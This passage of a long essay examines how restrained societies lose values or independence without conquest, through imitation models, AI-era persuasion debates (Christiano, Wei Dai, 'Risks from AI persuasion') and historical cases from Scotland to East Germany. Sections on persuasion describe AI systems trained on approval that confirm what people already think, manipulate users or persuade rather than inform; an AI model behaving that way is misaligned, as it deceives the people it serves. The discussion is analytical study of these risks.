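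Now suppose they sometimes compare their earnings with those of people across the border, and the chance of copying someone is proportional to the gap in earnings. Those who copy the neighbors do badly at first, and some give up, but others keep replacing them. If 5% of comparisons are with the neighboring village, lending stalls at about a tenth of the population. If slightly more than 6% are, lending passes the 40% mark and everyone adopts it. This requires no migration or threats, and the first village may not know that the second copied it.

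Boyd and Richerson found that beneficial norms can spread rapidly in this way, and that norms from different groups can combine. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, questions whether the process should be called group selection, since the norm must still benefit individuals to spread within the new group. People copy what they can see. If the lenders had earned their 10 by working every evening instead of being with their children, the other village might have noticed the earnings before the lost family time.

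Alternatively, groups with worse norms can break up. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how often this happened in New Guinea. Typically a clan lost a war, and its surviving members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%.

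Even at rates this high, a norm would spread slowly. Suppose clans without the norm dissolve at the median rate, clans with it never dissolve, and the survivors of both kinds replace the lost clans in proportion to their numbers. The norm would take about 600 years to go from 10% of clans to 90%. At the highest rate it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest nearly 7,000. In reality it would take even longer, because clans with the norm would also lose some wars through bad luck. Imitation isn't limited by how often clans dissolve, because a person can copy a neighbor many times in one generation.

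A militarily secure society can avoid the defeats that made New Guinea's clans dissolve, but its army does not stop people from copying their neighbors, and copying is likely to replace a culture faster than defeat does.

A clan can also die out while its culture survives. Turchin points out that New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, because rugged country kept most wars small and within a single language group. Richerson and colleagues add that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the wars favored. When a less successful group imitates another, it usually adopts only some of the other's traits. Santana and colleagues (2016) give the example of religious syncretism, in which people blend a new faith with an old one.

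### When differences survive contact

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1997) asked why cultural differences persist if people who meet become more alike. He simulated a ten-by-ten grid of villages. Each village's culture has five features, such as language, religion or dress, and each feature can take any of ten values. The computer picks a village and one of its neighbors at random. The chance that they interact equals the fraction of features they already share. If they interact, the first village copies the neighbor's value for one feature on which they differ. Two villages that share two of the five features have a 40% chance of interacting, which rises to 60% after they interact and share a third.

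Neighboring villages that share some cultural traits therefore tend to become identical, but they don't influence each other if they have none in common. Change stops when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different. Over 100 runs, the median number of surviving cultures was three. One culture took over the whole map in 14% of runs, and more than six survived in 10%.

Fewer cultures survived when each had more features or when villages had wider contact. With fifteen possible values per feature, an average of 20 cultures survived when there were five features and 1.4 when there were ten, because neighbors were then more likely to have at least one thing in common. Averaged over nine kinds of culture, 3.4 survived when each village had four neighbors and 1.5 when it had twelve. When Axelrod's colleagues let every village interact with every other, the diversity that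 local contact had sustained disappeared. He noted that rulers could slow the loss of diversity by cutting their citizens off from outsiders, though Burma and North Korea were already reconsidering whether isolation was worth its drawbacks.

Small cultures also had a disadvantage unrelated to merit. In a simple model, six villages stand in a row, four speaking one dialect and two another. Each time the two villages at the boundary interact, one adopts the other's dialect, with equal odds either way, until only one dialect is left. The larger dialect wins two times out of three because it starts with more villages. A custom's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that people preferred its replacement.

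Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, report that diversity in the model collapses if villages occasionally change a feature at random, because this can give two completely different neighbors something in common. They found that diversity is much more robust if several neighbors influence a village at once, because an isolated change then rarely spreads. Axelrod's prediction that large territories end up with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones failed the only real test he could find. In the Solomon Islands, islands smaller than 100 square miles had one language each, and larger ones had about one more for every additional 190 square miles. Languages there tend to split on large islands, and his model had no way for villages to become less alike.

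In Mira and Paredes's model, similarity between Galician and Castilian helped people in Galicia keep the weaker language, but in Axelrod's model, similarity to a neighbor makes a village more likely to adopt the neighbor's culture. The results differ because a Galician can add Castilian to what he already speaks, while one of Axelrod's villages must give up an old trait whenever it adopts a new one.

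### Whether values behave like languages

Some values, like Galician, can be held alongside others. A person can enjoy foreign films and local songs, or respect both enterprise and piety. Other values exclude each other, like the traits in Axelrod's villages, because nobody can both keep the Sabbath and open a shop on it. Values also differ in how much they depend on how many people share them. The last speaker of a language has nobody to speak it with, but a vegetarian can keep refusing meat when everyone around them eats it, and may even become more determined. In *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model* (1995), Axelrod lists this reaction, in which people exaggerate their differences when they meet, among the things his model omits. If it is common, contact could strengthen a small society's values.

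No one has measured how much each of these processes matters for values. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) concede that the quantitative roles of the various forces in actual cases are "scarcely known". The models also leave out anyone who tries to change a culture deliberately. A political scientist who reviewed Axelrod's paper complained: "No one makes choices. No one seeks to influence anyone else." A neighboring society that funds broadcasts might change a culture much faster than one that people merely imitate.

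The models also do not show whether a change is welcome. Suppose teachers in one region beat children for speaking their grandparents' language, while children in another region chose a more useful language after thinking it over. Census figures from the two regions could follow the same curve, and Abrams and Strogatz's method would then assign the declining language the same status in both. Only the first region would be a clear case of erosion, and someone would have to ask the families to find that out.

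## Arguments over whether persuasion favors the attacker

People can copy a neighbor who takes no interest in them, but a persuader wants them to change and can adjust methods until they do. A rival might study a society's members, choose which of them to approach, and try again after each failure. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how well a restrained society could withstand this.

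### How persuasion breaks the symmetry

Persuasion appears twice in Christiano's list of ways that strategy-stealing can fail, once as a source of fragility. Suppose an AI manages a family's fortune and does whatever the head of the family wants. If a rival persuades her to support his cause, the AI will spend the fortune on it, and he never has to outwit the AI or kill her. Similarly, a rival could redirect an obedient army by changing what its government wants.

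Persuasion would be a problem even if all values were equally easy to argue for. Each side can try to persuade the other, but a rival with fixed goals, such as an AI that no argument can sway or a government that has bound its machines to a doctrine, does not risk being persuaded itself. A society that is waiting so that it can decide what matters has to stay open to argument, because otherwise waiting would be pointless.

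Christiano expects isolation to work against this kind of attack. People could refuse to talk with outsiders except in settings controlled tightly enough to leave little room for manipulation. He doubts that they would accept this. Most people would happily keep their distance from dangerous machines, but if they cut themselves off from other people, they would lose friends, customers and news. A society that is trying to work out what it wants would also lose much of what it could learn from others. It might decide that isolation is worse than the risk of attack, even if it knows that isolation would work.

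The other entry, asymmetric persuasion, covers cases in which some values spread more easily than others. For example, a population might be split evenly between followers of a creed of ambition and followers of a creed of contentment, with both groups spending the same amount on missionaries. If the ambitious convert 3% of the contented each year and the contented convert 1% of the ambitious, the ambitious will make up 63% of the population after 17 years and eventually level off at 75%. The contented could copy their rivals' budget, software and methods and still lose followers, because the advantage lies in the creed itself, and they could copy that only by preaching ambition.

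The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests which values might have this advantage. Ideologies tend to grow if they urge their followers to convert others and to keep their beliefs. Two things now limit that growth. Parents and preachers pass on beliefs imperfectly, and ideas that fit the facts have some advantage over ideas that do not. Highly persuasive AI could weaken both limits. The belief that one should leave one's neighbors alone would probably do badly against such ideologies. But societies that do not seek to expand could also have the advantage. For example, a small country's short working week might appeal to its neighbor's tired workers more than anything the neighbor could offer in return.

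### Letting machines compete while people deliberate

In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to protect deliberation without asking anyone to stop competing. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while "competition" included making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting. Competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best, and he feared this would lead humanity somewhere it did not want to go. A general truce would remove the pressure, but it would have to cover economic growth as well as war, since growth can give one side an advantage later.

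Instead, two people, Alice and Bob, could hand the competition over to their AIs. The AIs would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe while Alice and Bob took their time deciding what they wanted. Alice and Bob would then tell the AIs how to use the influence they had gathered. If the AIs did their job well, what Alice and Bob decided would depend very little on how the fighting went. Christiano pictured people leading recognizable lives and changing themselves slowly, over ten years or perhaps a generation, though he admitted that events might not allow that much time. He thought that delaying space settlement would lose perhaps a billionth of the future's value per year.

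The plan suits a society that is undecided about expansion better than one that thinks expansion is wrong, because the society's AIs would have to gather resources as fast as everyone else's.

Christiano acknowledged that it also has trouble with persuasion, because conversation is part of both deliberation and competition, and he had no clean solution. Alice needs to hear about Bob's experience and his best arguments, but he can leave things out and play on her fears. Each also has a reason to hurry, since whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the other. They could promise not to manipulate each other, if they could agree on what that meant. They could also think separately for a long time, but then neither could be sure that the other still meant well.

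Slow talk has another disadvantage. While neither knows who will win, Alice and Bob both have reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. If their machines compete at full speed while they talk, Alice or Bob may win before they have agreed on anything, and the winner will have less reason to be generous. A society that expects its neighbors to outgrow it would do better to agree on terms early, even if it wants to take longer to settle its values.

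One commenter on the proposal worried that distrust would block the exchange of ideas altogether. Small communities whose members trusted one another could still reason together, but they could not pass on what they learned, because outsiders could not tell an honest insight from an attack. Even if a restrained society became wise over a century, its neighbors might refuse to listen.

Another commenter pointed out that if the AI does what its owner intends, rivals can try to change what she intends. She may also have no intention for the AI to follow. If a rival offers to buy rights to something that did not exist last year, her AI cannot infer whether she would sell. It has to ask her, which draws her back into the contest the AI was supposed to keep her out of. The commenter expected competition to keep producing such novelties until the owners felt overwhelmed.

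Wei Dai, who had also commented on the strategy-stealing essay, doubted that protected people would deliberate well. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other countries wanted to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. People also use beliefs to show loyalty and intelligence, much as they use clothes. He thought standards of reasoning might drift as aimlessly as fashion without competition to correct them.

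Christiano had already conceded part of this. He accepted that a community with terrible habits of thought normally loses out to others, but that if its AIs protect its share of the future, it can devote that share to something nobody would like. He hoped that milder kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live, could provide some of the same discipline. He also saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, but he could already see severe backsliding. Several people close to him were certain that an American election had been stolen, and he could not talk them out of it.

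Dai then guessed that failures of deliberation would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. He included cases in which people fall for bad ideas and then have their AIs lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% to harder ones. He thought that competition might prevent about half of the easier failures and few of the harder ones, so by his figures, removing competition would lose about 5% of the value. Neither man derived his estimate from data. The estimates differ largely because Christiano expected most people to eventually abandon a bad idea, and Dai asked him what would make them do so.

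Even Christiano thought the problem was about as important as AI alignment and received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. *Risks from AI persuasion* ranks persuasion alone lower, at perhaps a tenth of the danger of more standard alignment failures. Christiano worried most that people could make a mistake permanent. He was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, so that people would have time to recover from whatever had persuaded them.

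### Five things to measure

Calling persuasion "offense-dominant" can mean several things. A campaign might be cheap but wear off in a week, or last a lifetime but reach hardly anyone. Five measurements would make the claim easier to test:

| What to measure | Favors attack | Favors defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Restoring a belief costs more than shifting it | Restoring a belief costs less |
| Truth | False claims persuade as well as true ones | True claims persuade better for the same effort |
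| Durability | Changes outlast the campaign | People drift back when it stops |
| Access | Outsiders can talk to people often and at length | People control who reaches them |
| Defender's AI | It misses manipulation, or rejects everything unfamiliar | It catches manipulation and lets good arguments through |

An experimenter can pay to change people's minds, pay again to change them back, and compare the costs. If it costs $10 to win someone over and $4 to win them back, the ratio *r* is 0.4, which appears to favor the defender, though a neighbor twenty times as rich could still outspend it. The result also depends on which beliefs the experimenter tests. People profess some beliefs mainly to show which group they belong to, and *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that these are easier to change than beliefs that guide what people do, but also less consequential. Cheaply changing someone's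 opinion of a trade treaty is therefore weak evidence about the cost of changing their religion.

Experimenters can test whether truth helps persuaders by assigning equally skilled ones to argue for true and false claims, as some have done with AI. If truth has an advantage, liars have to work harder, but the advantage goes to whichever side is right, attacker or defender. If a neighboring society's medicine cures children whom local healers cannot, an audience that responds to truth will abandon the healers sooner. Truth protects a way of life only to the extent that it depends on true beliefs, and many ideals are neither true nor false.

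The way developers train AI may put truth at a disadvantage. *What failure looks like* contrasts persuading someone with helping them figure out what is true. Developers can measure persuasion quickly and improve it by trial and error. They cannot do the same for helping a voter work out whether a candidate would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can promptly check the answer. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they could report their opinions. It is hard to see how any sum could buy that many verified answers about how to live. Still, opinions reported just after a conversation may not last or affect what people do, so a developer who trained on them might produce an AI that is good only at getting people to agree politely.

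**Durability.** The faster people return to their old views, the more a persuader has to keep spending. If it costs $10 to persuade one person, keeping 200,000 people persuaded costs $200,000 a year when a tenth of them revert annually, but $1.8 million when nine-tenths do. A persuader can avoid much of this expense by winning people's trust, since each belief then has to last only until they return for more advice. Durability also matters less when a decision is permanent. Support that lasts a week is enough to win a referendum on selling a harbor. A society could require a second vote five years later, so that the buyer would have to sustain that support until then.

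*Risks from AI persuasion* argues from evolution that strangers are unlikely to be able to change people's important decisions in a short conversation. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so easy tricks should no longer work. Studies of brief political persuasion fit this argument. They often found that propaganda shifted the vote by only one or two percentage points, though the exposure was often only minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably have much more influence because they have much more time. An AI companion, tutor or therapist could spend that much time with millions of people at once. The essay estimates, with numbers it calls "very made-up," the chance that developers could build two kinds of persuasive AI well before AI becomes capable of long-term strategic planning. It gives 30% for a companion with the influence of a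 fairly charismatic and opinionated spouse, and 15% for an AI with an even chance of winning a given person's trust above all other sources, even after that person has heard that it might lie.

A speaker can reach people without getting them to listen. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the political scientist Little asks why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their mind, and he reviews five answers. The speaker may share the listener's interests, offer evidence that the listener can check, have a reputation to protect, or have committed in advance to a rule about what to report. Some messages may also be easier to send when they are true.

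Without such a reason to listen, advice can easily become worthless. A shop assistant who earns the same commission on two bicycles can tell a customer which one suits her. If he secretly earns slightly more on one, he will recommend it to everybody, and a customer who suspects this will ignore him. *Robust Communication* (2025) proves more generally that persuasion is impossible if the speaker's preferences are independent of the listener's and even slightly private.

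The proof assumes listeners who reason far more carefully than most people do. It is also less reassuring about an attractive neighbor than about a hostile one. An attractive neighbor may share some of its audience's interests, and it can offer evidence that anyone can check by visiting. Listeners may trust its advice on farming because its harvests are plainly better, and then extend that trust to its views on marriage.

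People could defend themselves with their own AI, which would screen what they read and warn them about manipulation. An experiment could test this by comparing people who face a persuasive AI alone with people who also have an AI adviser. The adviser should stop bad arguments without stopping good ones, because a filter that rejected everything foreign would block all foreign manipulation but also isolate the society.

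Telling good arguments from bad ones may be the harder task for a machine, for the same reason that truth is hard to train for. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that developers who train on customers' approval will tend to produce systems that confirm what people already think. It also predicts that parents who fear other people's AIs will become more determined to show their children only material that fits the parents' own views. In an extreme case, groups with different ideologies could become completely isolated from one another. Isolation would protect each group's values from outside influence, but it would also prevent their correction, and a society that had paused to reflect would have no new ideas to consider.

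### When a change of mind is a loss

A persuader could win on all five measures and leave people better off. A hypothetical example helps show what would make the result a loss. The people of a valley rest on the Sabbath, look after their elderly parents at home and care little about money. For thirty years they trade with a richer neighbor, watch its films and send their children to its universities. By the end, most of them work weekends and pay for nursing homes, and they say they prefer it. As far as anyone knows, nobody lied to or threatened them.

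Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most theories into three families. In one, manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target doesn't notice it. On that view, the neighbor manipulated the valley if it secretly paid for the films to change people's minds, but not if it openly ran a tourist office. But nagging and peer pressure also seem manipulative, and they are obvious to the target. A broader definition that covers every influence other than giving reasons would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for a job interview.

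In another group of theories, manipulating someone means tricking them into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago tricks Othello into jealousy. The films might do this by showing the neighbor's kitchens and leaving out its commutes. But some philosophers call it manipulation only if the manipulator himself regards the belief, desire or emotion as faulty, and the filmmakers may believe that kitchens matter more. In a third group, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. Students from the valley might give up the Sabbath because their new friends would laugh at them for keeping it.

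All of these theories require a manipulator. If the valley's people simply copied neighbors they admired, nobody manipulated them, but the founders might still be appalled. Value erosion depends on whether people would have endorsed the change beforehand, so it can happen without anyone doing wrong. Manipulation can also happen without erosion. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, but some of them would have made the same choice after a month of careful thought.

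The pull of the neighbor's wealth does not entitle its government to run a hidden campaign, though the neighbor might argue that since it can't help influencing the valley, it may as well do so on purpose. The Encyclopedia answers a similar defense of nudges, which are subtle attempts to steer people toward better choices. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate off the train.

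Honest argument can also leave people worse off. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls that his parents persuaded him to make phone calls by arguing that his aversion to them was unjustified and that calls had many benefits. He hated the calls, thinks they made his life worse, and went back to avoiding them once he lived on his own. The valley's elders may likewise be unable to explain why nobody should work on the Sabbath, even if the custom keeps families together. Alexander could stop making calls by himself, but the Sabbath would be harder to restore, because a family that resumed it alone would find that everyone it used to visit was at work.

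Christiano's willingness to defer to later generations gives more weight to the valley's children. He trusts moral change that happens as many people think and talk, adjust their norms a little at a time, and raise one generation after another. The valley's change was about as gradual. But he does not want competition to decide what people believe, and the neighbor's values may have attracted the valley mainly because the neighbor was rich. His case for deference is strong if the valley would have adopted the same values from a neighbor as poor as itself. Otherwise the case is weaker, unless those values had made the neighbor rich, in which case its wealth was evidence in their favor.

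Alexander argued in 2016 that the culture now spreading around the world is universal rather than Western. It consists of whatever people choose when nothing stops them, including effective medicine, Coca-Cola and more equal roles for men and women. It started in the West because the West industrialized first, and it displaced Europe's traditions along with everyone else's. He argued that other cultures can survive only behind natural barriers, such as high mountains, or with some form of censorship.

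If Alexander is right, the valley has found out what works. *How's it going with the universal cultural takeover* replies that he confuses products with values. People need no cultural learning to enjoy sugar, and someone who drinks Coke may reject everything else about the country it came from. Ideas also spread because people associate them with success. Businessmen all over the world, for example, wear ties to look rich. If that is why the valley changed, its new values may lose their appeal when the neighbor's economy falters. A commenter on Alexander's essay added that many countries took up the industrial package because they would otherwise have faced invasion. With less to fear, they might have adopted only the medicine.

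Alexander himself did not think free choice settled the matter, since heroin would also spread from country to country if nobody controlled it. Choices that are good for each person may also be bad for everyone together. Suppose the valley has 100 shopkeepers, and each one who opens on the Sabbath earns an extra $3 but spoils the day for all 100, including himself, by 10 cents' worth each. Each gains $2.90 by opening, whatever the others do, but when all of them open, each earns $3 and loses $10. They all chose freely, yet they would all vote for a law to close the shops. If each opening did only a cent's worth of harm to each shopkeeper, they would all be better off with the shops open.

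Some members may have wanted the change all along. Alexander notes that old Tibet, whose culture many outsiders want to protect, gouged out the eyes of serfs who tried to run away. Nothing so terrible happened in the valley, but if daughters did most of the nursing, they may have wanted nursing homes long before the first film arrived. They might have welcomed a change that their parents saw as erosion. Anyone judging what "the valley" would have endorsed has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

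Alexander ended up undecided, and preferred to let people choose either side as long as they committed no atrocities. But he also thought it reasonable to want one's own culture to continue even if it is worse in some respects than its replacement. He cites a joke that we should stop protecting human values and reprogram people to like hydrogen, since it is so plentiful. They would be easier to satisfy, but he would still refuse. For the same reason, the valley's founders can regard the new way of life as a loss even if their grandchildren are happier. The grandchildren's happiness doesn't prove the founders wrong, because people manipulated into the same values might be just as happy.

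## Historical cases of absorption without conquest

Many societies have given up their independence or their customs without first losing a war, and their histories can help test the arguments about growth, purchase, imitation and persuasion. The cases can be compared by asking whether the society was safe from attack, which of these routes contributed most to the loss, and whether anyone had soldiers ready in case that route failed.

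| Case | Safe from attack? | Main route | Force in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1698–1707 | No | Trade pressure and payment | English troops near the border |
| Mexican Texas, 1821–1836 | Only partly | Migration | The settlers' own, and then war |
| Hawaii, 1848–1898 | No | Land purchase and trade dependence | Armed planters, then US marines |
| East Germany, 1989–1990 | Yes, until Soviet protection lapsed | Emigration and a free vote | Soviet troops, who stayed in barracks |
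| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes | Disputed | Its own army, which it used little |
| Manchus in China, 1644–1912 | Mostly, as conquerors | Cultural absorption | Their own |
| German customs union, 1834–1866 | No | Trade dependence | Prussia's army |

### Scotland, Texas and Hawaii

In the 1690s Scotland shared a monarch with England but had its own parliament. Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Darien Scheme* explains that England's Navigation Acts shut Scottish merchants out of its colonies, so in 1695 the Scottish parliament set up a company to win a share of colonial trade. The company tried to found a colony at Darien, on the isthmus of Panama. Of the sixteen ships that sailed from 1698 onward, only one returned. Historic UK's article of the same name puts the losses at more than 2,000 lives and £500,000, which almost bankrupted the country.

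England then threatened what trade the Scots had left. Its Alien Act of 1705 would have treated them as foreigners and kept out their linen, coal and cattle unless they opened talks or accepted England's choice of the next monarch. Many Scots were furious with England, and an Edinburgh court had an English sea captain hanged on flimsy evidence. According to British History Online, the debates in the English parliament "brought back a more sober sense of reality."

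Under the union treaty, Scotland also received £398,085 10s., a sum called the Equivalent, in return for helping to pay England's debts. British History Online's *Treasury Warrants* lists annual customs and excise revenue of about £2.3 million for England and £63,500 for Scotland, or one thirty-sixth as much. The Equivalent was worth about six years of Scottish revenue from these taxes. Part of it went to investors in the Darien company, some of whom sat in the parliament that approved the union.

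Few countries have come closer than Scotland to selling their independence, but Scotland was not militarily secure. England had occupied it in the 1650s and moved troops toward the border while the Scottish parliament debated the treaty of union, so nobody can tell whether the money and the trade threat would have been enough without the military threat. Scotland lost its parliament, but its way of life changed much less because it kept its church and its courts.

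Mexico invited Americans to settle in its thinly populated province of Texas. *The Quarterly of the Texas State Historical Association* (1903) reports that settlers got land and equal rights if they swore allegiance to Mexico and accepted the Catholic faith. Mexico expected to absorb them, but when General Manuel Mier y Terán inspected the province, he reported that most of the Americans kept apart from Mexicans and ignored the state's restrictions on slavery. In April 1830 Mexico banned further immigration from the United States.

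The ban had a large exception. That June Stephen Austin, who ran the biggest colony, wrote to his cousin that the law would be "a dead letter" there because one of its articles exempted him. Exploros, a teaching site, says that the law did slow immigration, but that Austin also won an exemption for a second colony. Other Americans came illegally. By the middle of the decade, Americans outnumbered Spanish-speaking Texans several times over.

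Austin also claimed that the settlers had been "becoming sincerely attached" to Mexico and did not want to join the United States. He had a motive to say this, because he made his living by bringing them in. If he was even partly right, the ban antagonized the settlers when it was already too late to keep their numbers small. According to the East Texas Historical Association's *The Law of April 6, 1830* (2024), he knew that slavery could also provoke a revolt. Migration had given the settlers the numbers to rebel in 1835, but they won independence only after defeating Mexico in battle the following year.

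In 1848 King Kamehameha III of Hawaii began dividing the land into private holdings, and two years later the kingdom passed a law letting foreigners buy it. Sugar then made the land valuable. According to Teaching American History, people in the sugar business pressed the United States for trade advantages and won them in an 1875 treaty that let Hawaiian sugar in duty-free. Meanwhile, cholera, smallpox and leprosy were killing native Hawaiians. They were a minority in the islands by 1891, according to a course page from the University of Texas at Austin.

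The treaty produced the kind of dependence that Hirschman later described. In 1890 the United States let in sugar from everywhere duty-free and paid a bounty to its own growers, which eliminated Hawaii's advantage. The islands' sugar exports fell from $13 million to $8 million within two years, according to a Macmillan textbook. The planters had no other market as good, while American customers could buy sugar elsewhere. The planters would qualify for the bounty if the United States annexed Hawaii.

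Even so, the planters used force at both decisive moments. In 1887, according to National Geographic, they forced King Kalākaua at gunpoint to sign a new constitution that stripped the monarchy of most of its power. When Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to win that power back in January 1893, a group led by the lawyer Lorrin Thurston overthrew her. The American minister had promised Thurston he would land marines, and he did. An inquiry for President Cleveland concluded that the coup would have failed without them, though a Senate committee disputed this in 1894. The United States annexed the islands in 1898. By then foreigners had owned much of the land and run the main industry for decades, but they had not trusted their wealth alone to protect their control from a monarch with native support.

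### East Germany

East Germany is a much closer match for the claim that a society can be safe from invasion and still disappear. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers lived there, and no Western government was going to attack it. The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 quotes the historian Mark Kramer, who calls the country "the keystone of the Warsaw Pact," the Soviet-led military alliance.

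East Germany's rulers had more to fear from their own citizens, who could move to West Germany, a richer and freer country where people spoke their language and they received citizenship on arrival. From 1961 a wall kept them in. In this case, Soviet force held the society together until that backing fell away in 1989. Beissinger's *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (2009) notes that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had privately indicated that Eastern Europe's governments could not count on Soviet help against their own people. That year, some East Germans fled west through neighboring countries while others marched at home, and the wall opened in November. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) credits the combination of flight and protest with bringing down the regime.

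East Germans kept leaving after they no longer had to escape. More than 70,000 left in January 1990, according to Chronik der Mauer's *January 1990*, out of a population of about 16 million. At that rate, the country would have lost half its population in less than ten years. A quarter of a million left in the first half of the year, and *Monetary, Economic and Social Union*, a page from an online history of the revolution, adds that most were young and well educated. Their departure gave others a reason to follow, since a town is a worse place to live without its nurses and electricians.

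Emigration also strengthened West Germany's bargaining position. Its government refused to provide the money that would have stabilized the East German economy. According to Chronik der Mauer, the cabinet offered immediate talks on a currency union on 7 February, citing the emigration and East Germany's desperate economic state. West Germany would help East Germans as part of its own system, but not as a separate country. This was a form of pressure, although no government has to finance its neighbor. By then, even East Germany's communist prime minister, Hans Modrow, had returned from Moscow with a plan for unification.

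East German voters wanted faster unification. On 18 March 1990 the country held its first free parliamentary election, with 24 parties and groups on the ballot and a turnout of 93%. According to Chronik der Mauer, the result contradicted all predictions. The Alliance for Germany, which campaigned for rapid unification, won 48% of the vote, and the liberals, who also wanted rapid unification, won another 5%. The civil rights groups that had helped start the revolution ran as Alliance 90 and won 2.9%. Many of their members had hoped for a reformed East Germany that would develop gradually and in its own way, so they were the closest the country had to advocates of a restrained society. German History in Documents and Images' *Results of the Volkskammer Election (March 18, 1990)* interprets the returns as overwhelming support for unification and a clear majority for quick monetary union.

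Outsiders had tried to persuade these voters. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *March 1990* recounts that prominent West German politicians spoke for their partner parties at rallies that drew tens of thousands, and most East Germans had watched West German television for years. But voters could check much of what they heard. In the first four weeks of 1990, East Germans made around ten million visits to the West, where they could look at the shops and ask their relatives about rents. They could find out much less about what would happen to their own jobs.

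On 1 July East Germany adopted the West German mark. Wages, rents and pensions converted at one to one, which protected households but left employers paying in a currency worth far more than the old one. In August the East German parliament voted to join West Germany from 3 October. According to DW, eastern output fell by a third within a few months, and unemployment soon climbed to 20%.

West Germans acquired most of their property in the East by buying it after these decisions. A public agency, the Treuhand, took over more than 10,000 state companies with about 4 million employees. By the end of 1994 it had sold almost 60% of them, liquidated about 30%, and returned most of the rest to former owners or handed them to towns. Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk (2023), in *The Big Sell*, followed these firms for up to twenty years. They found that the agency was more likely to sell firms that were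 more productive at the start, and that the buyers of these firms were more likely to be West German. By 1995, West Germans had acquired 51% of the firms in the sample, and these firms accounted for 64% of the sample's turnover and 68% of its jobs, according to ZEW's *Treuhand Sold Productive Firms Mainly to West German Buyers*. The sample leaves out shops, restaurants and hotels, most of which went to East Germans.

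This enormous buyout followed the loss of independence, so it cannot explain that loss. Unusually for a sale, the seller lost money. An earlier study of 183 major East German enterprises had found that all but one spent more to make their exports than they could earn from them. To sell such companies, the agency paid off debts and gave grants that often exceeded the price. It lost 256 billion marks, which the federal government covered.

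Mergele and colleagues found that firms with West German owners survived more often than firms with local ones, although many East Germans suspected that western firms were buying competitors in order to close them. The sale still left a lasting gap. Households in western Germany are about twice as wealthy as those in the East, partly because of the difference in business ownership. Thirty years later, only one East German in ten judged the agency's work a success.

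The March 1990 election is good evidence that East Germans chose to join the West, but not that they would have endorsed what followed, because they voted before the Treuhand had sold anything. Someone could vote for the West German mark in 1990 and bitterly regret the sale of her factory in 1992 without contradicting herself.

Comparison with Poland and Hungary helps explain why East Germany ceased to exist. Both countries lost Soviet protection at the same time, were close to the same rich West and gave up communism, but they survived as states. Poles had a nation of their own to keep. East Germany's main claim to be a separate country was its socialism, which its citizens could abandon without giving up their language, their history or, as most saw it, their nationality. A society with a distinct identity would probably be harder to absorb this way. It is also doubtful that East Germans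 lost many values they had ever held, given that the state had needed a wall to keep them from leaving.

### The Soviet Union

In 1991 the Soviet Union had four million troops and five thousand nuclear missiles, according to Pushkin House's *Collapse*. No foreign army crossed its borders. That December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to replace it with a loose commonwealth, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist before the end of the month. Historians still disagree about why it collapsed.

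Many explanations of the Soviet collapse begin with the economy. Barnes (2011) surveys arguments that Gorbachev had to launch his reforms because oil revenue had fallen, because he could not match American military spending, or because the Soviet model had reached a dead end. Oil prices did collapse in the mid-1980s, and American Affairs reports that foreign debt rose by 45% as a result. But the same article, quoting the historian Stephen Kotkin, describes the country at that time as "lethargically stable." In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok blames the reforms more than the decline they were supposed to reverse. The government issued rubles until inflation made people's savings worthless, and by the time Ukraine left, according to bne IntelliNews's review of the book, the state's finances had already collapsed.

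In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, a review of Zubok, Beissinger (2023) replies that financial crises are common but countries rarely break up. He cites a study of 69 countries between 1900 and 2011, in which 46% had at least one sovereign debt crisis and 94% had a period of runaway inflation. Fewer than 7% of such episodes led to a coup attempt or a mass revolt, let alone a breakup. An economic explanation also has trouble accounting for how the Soviet Union split, since inflation hurt Russians and Estonians alike but they ended up in separate states.

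Beissinger himself gives much more weight to nationalism. He counted thousands of demonstrations in the last Soviet years, and those with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many people. The difference between nationalist and economic demands was even larger, although living standards were falling fast. Up to a million Armenians demonstrated in Yerevan in 1988, and the next year up to a million people joined hands across Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In December 1991, 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

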